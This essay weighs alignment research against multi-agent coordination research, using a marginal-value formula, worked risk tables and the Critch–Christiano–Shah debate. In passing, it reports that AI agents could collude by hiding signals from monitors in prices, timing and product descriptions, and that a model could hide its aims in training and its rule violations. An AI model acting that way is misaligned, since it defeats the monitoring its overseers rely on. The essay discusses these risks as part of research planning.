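Even if alignment failures account for more of the expected loss, the next researcher might reduce it more by working on coordination. One more person may add much more to a field of twenty than to a field of a thousand. But a field can be small because nobody has found a good way to work on its problem, and then another person may not help much. Dividing a research budget therefore means comparing the *marginal value* of each field, which is how much the next unit of effort would reduce the expected loss.

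### What the next unit of effort achieves

Let $a$ be the chance that misaligned AI systems cause a catastrophe. Let $d$ be the chance that rivals whose systems serve them well cause one anyway, because they have no agreement. Humanity avoids both with probability

$$S=(1-a)(1-d).$$

Suppose that each risk falls as a power of the total effort people have spent on it, $E_A$ for alignment and $E_C$ for coordination:

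$$a = k_A E_A^{-\tau_A}, \qquad d = k_C E_C^{-\tau_C}.$$

The exponents $\tau_A$ and $\tau_C$ measure tractability. If an exponent is 0.1, doubling the effort cuts the risk by about 7 per cent of its current size. The constants $k_A$ and $k_C$ set the starting levels and cancel out.

One more unit of alignment effort lowers $a$ by $\tau_A a/E_A$. This helps only if rivalry would not have caused a catastrophe anyway, which has probability $1-d$, so $S$ rises by $(1-d)\tau_A a/E_A$. By the same reasoning, one more unit of coordination effort raises $S$ by $(1-a)\tau_C d/E_C$. Dividing the gain from coordination by the gain from alignment gives

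$$\frac{\text{value of coordination work}}{\text{value of alignment work}}=\frac{d/(1-d)}{a/(1-a)}\times\frac{\tau_C}{\tau_A}\times\frac{E_A}{E_C}.$$

The quantity $d/(1-d)$ is the odds of a coordination catastrophe, and $a/(1-a)$ is the odds of an alignment catastrophe. If the result is above 1, the next unit of effort does more good in coordination.

Suppose there are 100 alignment researchers and 10 coordination researchers, $a$ is 3 per cent, $d$ is 10 per cent, and both exponents are 0.1. One more alignment researcher enlarges that field by 1 per cent and lowers $a$ to about 2.997 per cent, while one more coordination researcher enlarges that field by 10 per cent and lowers $d$ to about 9.905 per cent. The extra coordination researcher therefore adds about 34 times as much to $S$ as the extra alignment researcher. The formula gives 36 because it applies to very small additions, not to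 a whole researcher.

The table uses two invented pairs of risks. In the rivalry-heavy pair, $a$ is 3 per cent and $d$ is 10 per cent. These figures are loosely modelled on the bets Critch offered in 2021, although part of his 10 per cent is alignment risk. In the misalignment-heavy pair, $a$ is 10 per cent and $d$ is 2 per cent. The 10 per cent matches Shah's estimate of the risk from AI systems that aren't trying to do what their principals want, if nobody motivated by the long-term future intervened. Shah was much more optimistic than Critch about governance, but the 2 per cent is not his figure.

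| $a$ | $d$ | Tractability of coordination relative to alignment | Effort 32 to 1 | Effort 10 to 1 | Effort 5 to 1 | Effort 1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 10% | Equal | 115 | 36 | 18 | 3.6 |
| 3% | 10% | One fifth | 23 | 7.2 | 3.6 | 0.72 |
| 10% | 2% | Equal | 5.9 | 1.8 | 0.92 | 0.18 |
| 10% | 2% | One fifth | 1.2 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

Suppose misalignment carries most of the risk and the two problems are equally tractable. The next researcher should then work on coordination if alignment already gets ten times as much effort as coordination, but on alignment if it gets only five times as much.

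The counts of benchmarks and papers ranged from about 1 to 1 up to 5 to 1. The 32 to 1 comes from *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, an annual survey by Arb Research that organises about 800 links by research agenda. Its six agendas under "Multi-agent first" list 62 outputs, so the ratio of other work to multi-agent work is about 12 to 1. Only 24 of the 62 concern theory or tools for aligning several AI systems, and counting just those raises the ratio to about 32 to 1. These figures are rough because the other links include tests of what models can do as well as alignment work, the review leaves out policy, and a reader found three invented titles in one section. The links also mostly cover one year's output, while $E_A$ and $E_C$ are totals to date.

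The review also estimates that more than 500 full-time staff at the laboratories adjust models' behaviour after their main training. If all of them do alignment research, the true ratio could be far above 32 to 1. But they belong in $E_A$ only if their work makes a catastrophe less likely, and Christiano doubts that much of it does.

The formula gives the direction to move effort, but not how far. Suppose alignment starts with ten times as much effort as coordination, both exponents are 0.1, and alignment effort stays constant. Coordination effort should then grow until another researcher would add the same value in either field. That means growth of about 70 per cent if the risks are misalignment-heavy, and about 25-fold if they are rivalry-heavy. Critics and supporters of Critch could therefore agree on the next few hires but disagree widely about what the field should look like in ten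 years.

### Effects missing from the formula

The formula treats the two risks as separate, but an agreement to test for longer, like the one the rival brokers lacked, also prevents alignment failures. Let 1 per cent more coordination effort lower $a$ by $\sigma$ per cent. The ratio of marginal values then rises by

$$\frac{\sigma}{\tau_A}\times\frac{E_A}{E_C}.$$

If effort is 10 to 1, and a 1 per cent increase in coordination work lowers $a$ by a tenth as much as a 1 per cent increase in alignment work, this adds 1 to the ratio. The least favourable case for coordination in the 10 to 1 column then rises from 0.37 to 1.37. The increase applies only to work that slows a race or makes testing more thorough. A method that helps two trading agents split a profit does not lower $a$.

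Alignment research could also raise $d$, if Critch is right that it speeds up deployment. Suppose $d$ rises by some percentage for every 1 per cent by which alignment research lowers $a$. The research does net harm if that percentage is above 0.28 with rivalry-heavy risks, or above 5.4 with misalignment-heavy risks. Critch's claim that alignment work is generally unhelpful to existential safety is therefore much easier to defend if one accepts his view of the risks. If Kosoy and Shulman are right that aligned systems could do cooperation research themselves, alignment work lowers $d$ and is worth more.

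Some projects lower both risks. Shah pointed out that governments tend to demand properties they can only describe vaguely, such as that a chatbot should never deceive people into thinking it is human. To meet that demand, researchers have to turn the description into a training signal and check that the system still complies in new conditions. Both steps are alignment research, and Critch wants them for governance. Another commenter imagined an AI system that helps two people draw up a contract within limits set by a third. Building it would first require knowing how to make a system reliably follow one person's wishes.

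A very high $a$ weakens the case for most coordination work, because a good treaty between rivals does little good if their systems turn on them. If $a$ is 90 per cent and $d$ is 10 per cent, the ratio at 10 to 1 and equal tractability is only 0.12. But the extra term for slowing a race does not depend on $a$, so someone who expects alignment to fail could still care a great deal about an agreement to stop building AI systems, though they should care little about how those systems bargain.

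The formula also counts only past effort, while Critch's argument relies on what companies will do later. If they are going to multiply alignment effort tenfold before the danger arrives, today's alignment researcher matters about a tenth as much. Christiano gave several reasons for starting early anyway:

- A few people make a large proportional difference now, because few work on the problem.
- Fields are hard to expand quickly, so the people who train newcomers have a large influence on what a later investment achieves.
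- AI progress may be too fast for anyone to improvise a solution at the last moment.
- Commercial pressure may stop short of a safe level, because misaligned systems can satisfy customers and pass audits.

The last reason weakens Critch's argument the most, because it means that some of the expected investment would not lower $a$. The reasons about timing apply equally to coordination research, which is smaller and will probably have to expand faster.

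### When the risks are uncertain

A funder who can't decide between the two pairs of risks should average the gains from each kind of work, not the ratios. The table gives the gains in arbitrary units, assuming effort is split 10 to 1 and coordination is a fifth as tractable as alignment.

| Risks | Gain from alignment work | Gain from coordination work |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry-heavy | 27 | 194 |
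| Misalignment-heavy | 98 | 36 |
| Average, if each is equally likely | 62.5 | 115 |

If the two worlds are equally likely, the average gain from coordination is 1.8 times the average gain from alignment. Averaging the two worlds' ratios, 7.2 and 0.37, would give 3.8 and exaggerate the advantage. Coordination is then the better choice because this funder loses more by neglecting it in a rivalry-heavy world than by overspending on it in a misalignment-heavy one. Alignment becomes the better choice if the funder thinks the misalignment-heavy world is more than about 73 per cent likely.

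### Where Critch, Christiano and Shah would send people

Critch's advice was mainly about newcomers. He said that a new researcher with Christiano's talents and concern for human survival would do more good on problems with many agents and many stakeholders than on alignment. He did not want to convert people who already worked on alignment, unless they were naturally interested, and told Christiano more than once that he wasn't asking him to quit. He most wanted to recruit researchers who would otherwise have worked on making AI more capable. Moving one of them into multi/multi research takes no one away from alignment, so the choice is easier than the formula suggests.

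Some of the disagreement was about tone. Critch complained that alignment researchers heard "this isn't the most valuable thing at the margin" as an instruction to stop. He wondered whether he should just ask people to encourage both kinds of work, so that newcomers would have more ways to contribute. Christiano thought this request would probably meet less resistance, but noted that Critch had also made stronger claims, including that research on learning people's preferences is not particularly helpful. Christiano read Critch's posts as attempts to change what junior researchers work on.

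Christiano agreed that people who want to reduce the risk of extinction can reasonably work on using AI to make cooperation easier. He ranked improvements in cooperation above some ways of making people more capable, such as giving them bigger brains, and below others, such as making institutions' beliefs more accurate. But he doubted the value of the technical work Critch recommended. He thought coordinating well-aligned AI systems would be much like coordinating people, so research on how existing institutions cooperate would usually be worth more than multi-agent reinforcement learning or computational social choice.

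Critch agreed with much of this but thought Christiano undervalued technical ideas. He gave the example of blockchain technology, which lets people write "smart contracts", agreements that a shared computer program carries out automatically. He didn't expect blockchain to save the world, but it was a technical insight that had changed how people could cooperate, and he thought more such insights were worth looking for. In the formula, both men can accept a large $d$ and still disagree about $\tau_C$, which Christiano considers low for computer science and higher for reforming institutions.

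One commenter asked Christiano why anyone would put all their hopes on alignment when the alternative was relatively neglected. He replied that he was not doing so, and was trying to understand why someone would think the alternative much more important even before considering neglect. Readers of Critch often run these two arguments, importance and neglect, together. If most of the risk comes from rivalry and the two fields are equally tractable, coordination work is worth 3.6 times as much as alignment work even when both have received the same effort. The case for coordination work rests entirely on how little effort it has received relative to alignment if most of the risk comes from misalignment.

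Shah guessed that, all else equal, technical researchers would do more good on alignment. But he expected this difference to matter much less than which topic a person finds more interesting. Critch agreed emphatically. Shah later said his conversations with Critch had convinced him that it was not very important to find out which topic was better to work on at the margin.

Shah's view makes sense only if the ratio is fairly close to 1. A person might be two or three times more productive on a subject they love, which is enough to outweigh a ratio of 1.8 but not one of 36. So Critch's agreement is surprising given his figures, unless he also thought that coordination was harder to make progress on or that an uninterested researcher would achieve almost nothing.

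### Recommendations since 2025

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) observes that the vast majority of AI safety research has dealt with a single AI system, often with a single human in mind, and calls for more work on getting systems to cooperate on their principals' behalf. It gives the same reason as Critch, that alignment is not enough.

*Expert Survey* asked researchers to rate 105 technical areas, and all of the areas on multi-agent systems ranked in the top 30. For grants of less than $10 million over the next two years, it recommends independent tests of dangerous capabilities, tools for overseeing AI, and multi-agent testbeds (controlled settings for studying how agents interact). It describes this work as underfunded relative to the risk. IAPS, the think tank behind the survey, also proposed four goals for the US government's 2025 plan for AI research, one of which was to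 evaluate, secure and support multi-agent systems.

The survey's definitions and scoring limit what we can conclude from these rankings about Critch's argument. An area counted as important if solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. A cascade of errors among trading agents could pass that threshold without threatening humanity. An area counted as tractable if another $10 million over two years would produce significant, measurable progress. This already partly reflects how crowded the area is, so multiplying the survey's scores by the effort ratio would count neglect twice. The scores measure how strongly experts agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, so a 4 does not mean twice the progress of a 2.

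The survey does give a reason to doubt that coordination work is only a fifth as tractable. Experts rated eight areas as important but not tractable at $10 million. Some were about security engineering, and others were about understanding what goes on inside a model, including how to find out what it knows but does not reveal, which is central to the hardest part of alignment. But the survey deliberately left out governance and policy, where Christiano expected most useful coordination work to be. Only 53 of the 515 invited researchers took part, and the top-ranked area had three ratings for importance and four for tractability.

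### Four kinds of multi/multi project

Research on many principals and many systems includes projects that rely on quite different assumptions, so a funder could reject one kind of project and still have good reason to fund another.

| Kind of project | The premise it depends on most | Does it also reduce alignment failures? |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation and commitment methods | Well-aligned systems would bargain badly, and could not fix this themselves in time | Rarely |
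| Transparency between rivals' systems | Rivals want an agreement but cannot check that others are keeping it | Yes |
| Evaluations with several principals | Behaviour in tests predicts behaviour between real rivals | Sometimes |
| Institutions | Somebody can detect violations and penalise every party | Yes, if the rules slow a race or constrain misaligned agents |

Negotiation and commitment methods would let AI systems propose deals, bind themselves to them, and avoid threats that end in war. *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* (stefan.torges, 2021) supports this work by arguing that several powerful systems could fail catastrophically at bargaining, and that aligning them does not sufficiently address the danger. One of Critch's readers asked why several automated chief executives, if fairly well aligned, wouldn't see the danger coming, propose a scheme to their boards,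 and broker it with the other companies. If they would, aligned systems could develop the methods that Critch wanted people to invest in. The case for waiting therefore applies most strongly to negotiation research, except for work on preventing hasty, irreversible commitments. Negotiation methods also carry the clearest danger of helping misaligned systems collude.

Transparency research would help a government or company verify what a rival's system will do. A reliable inspection method could let the two governments give up the automatic threats they keep because neither can check on the other. It would not help if one of them preferred to have the advantage, or if opening a military system to inspectors revealed how to defeat it. But a developer could use the same tools to find hidden aims in its own system, so the research has value even if rivals refuse to inspect each other's systems.

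That makes transparency a good hedge. Suppose a project cuts both $a$ and $d$ by 1 per cent of their current size. It raises the chance of avoiding both catastrophes by 0.124 percentage points if the risks are rivalry-heavy and by 0.116 if they are misalignment-heavy. These gains are so close that the funder hardly needs to know which case is right. But if rivals never agree to use a transparency tool, it loses the value that comes from lowering $d$, which is most of its value in the rivalry-heavy case.

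Evaluations with several principals, such as the experiment with paid participants and rival agents, test how agents behave when the people they serve want different things. A funder can support these projects without believing that coordination failures are large, because the projects are partly meant to find out whether they are. For the funder who gave the two pairs of risks equal weight, knowing which pair was right would raise the average gain from 115 to 146, because the money could go to the better field. That knowledge is worth up to about a fifth of the budget. No real experiment would settle the matter completely, since people playing for small sums may act very differently from governments with armies. But an experiment can be cheap. If well-aligned agents regularly agreed to be careful without help, negotiation research would look much less urgent, and money could move to transparency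 or alignment.

Institutions change what AI systems and their owners gain from behaving badly. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "governance graph", a map of which agents may act, what others can observe, which actions carry penalties, and how to record and review evidence. Monitors would watch the agents as they work, and rewards and penalties would make obeying the rules each agent's best choice.

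The game of the two rival firms shows how this could work. A firm gains 1 more by going fast than by being careful, whatever its rival does. A fine of more than 1 for going fast makes both firms careful, without either agent having to learn to negotiate. If inspectors catch only half of the violations, the fine has to exceed 2, and if they catch one in ten, it has to exceed 10. Detection is the weak point, and Pierucci and colleagues themselves cite evidence that agents can hide signals to each other in prices, timing and product descriptions that look harmless to a monitor.

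The owner of an online marketplace could impose such fines on every agent that trades there. No one has that power over two governments with nuclear weapons, so an institution for them depends on an agreement they have yet to reach. However, institutions depend less on good alignment than negotiation research does. Pierucci and colleagues expect advanced models to acquire goals their developers did not intend, and they argue for institutions partly because rules enforced from outside could still restrain such models. But a model that can hide its aims in training may also hide its violations of those rules.

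Institutions can also serve the wrong people. A commenter on Critch's 2020 post warned that companies often capture their regulators, who then treat established firms leniently and newcomers harshly. He objected to praising accountability in general when many actual demands for it are unjust or useless. Critch defended the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, saying it had started a process in which governments limit what technology companies' systems may do with information about people. He agreed that researchers should support only legitimate demands. A funder of institutional work therefore has to judge both the rule and the method for enforcing it.

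### What a company, a public funder and a researcher should weigh

A company should ask which safety work it would do anyway to satisfy its customers. Training a model to follow instructions helps sell it, so spending the safety budget on that may add nothing. Money for finding hidden aims, or for studying behaviour on tasks too hard for users to check, is more likely to fund work that would not otherwise happen. Unlike outsiders, the company also has access to its own models and to records of how customers' agents treat each other. It is therefore well placed to run evaluations with several principals, especially if another developer contributes its own agents.

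The company is also responsible for the side effects of its research. If an alignment method mostly lets it release a more powerful system sooner, some of the benefit is lost unless the company uses the time it gains for testing. Because of the danger of collusion, it should be slower to publish bargaining methods than ways of verifying what a system will do. Since it can't end a race by holding back alone, supporting common rules may achieve more than any research it could fund.

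Public funders should look for work that no company has reason to buy, such as protection for people with no agent in a deal. They can also spread their money across fields, which suits a problem where the value of each field falls as it grows. A funder with $10 million could reasonably put part of it into testbeds with several principals and wait for the results before paying for a large programme on negotiation. A funder with $100 million also has to consider the deep study of how models work, which *Expert Survey* rated as important but unlikely to yield much from a small two-year grant. Ranking projects only by visible progress within two years would exclude that work.

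Governments can also pay for inspectors, courts and negotiators, and they are the only funders who can make the results binding. If this spending slows a race, it reduces both risks. Judging by the extra term in the formula, even a small reduction in alignment failures could matter more than a large improvement in how AI agents bargain.

A single researcher changes neither field much, so the researcher's own skills matter more than the exact ratio. Someone who is three times as productive on alignment should choose it unless they think the next unit of coordination work is worth more than three times as much. The formula probably also overstates what a newcomer can do in a very small field. An eleventh researcher adds 10 per cent to a field of ten only if they can find a supervisor, colleagues who can spot mistakes, and a question precise enough to answer. An experienced researcher with a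 clear project is better placed to contribute to such a field than a student who needs training.

Someone undecided could learn a skill that both fields need, such as interpreting what a model is doing or designing tests that agents can't easily cheat, and then move between the fields as the evidence changes. Specialising in bargaining theory is a bigger bet that well-aligned systems will fail to reach agreements and won't solve that problem themselves. It may be a good bet for a few people, especially those who would otherwise spend their careers making AI systems more powerful.
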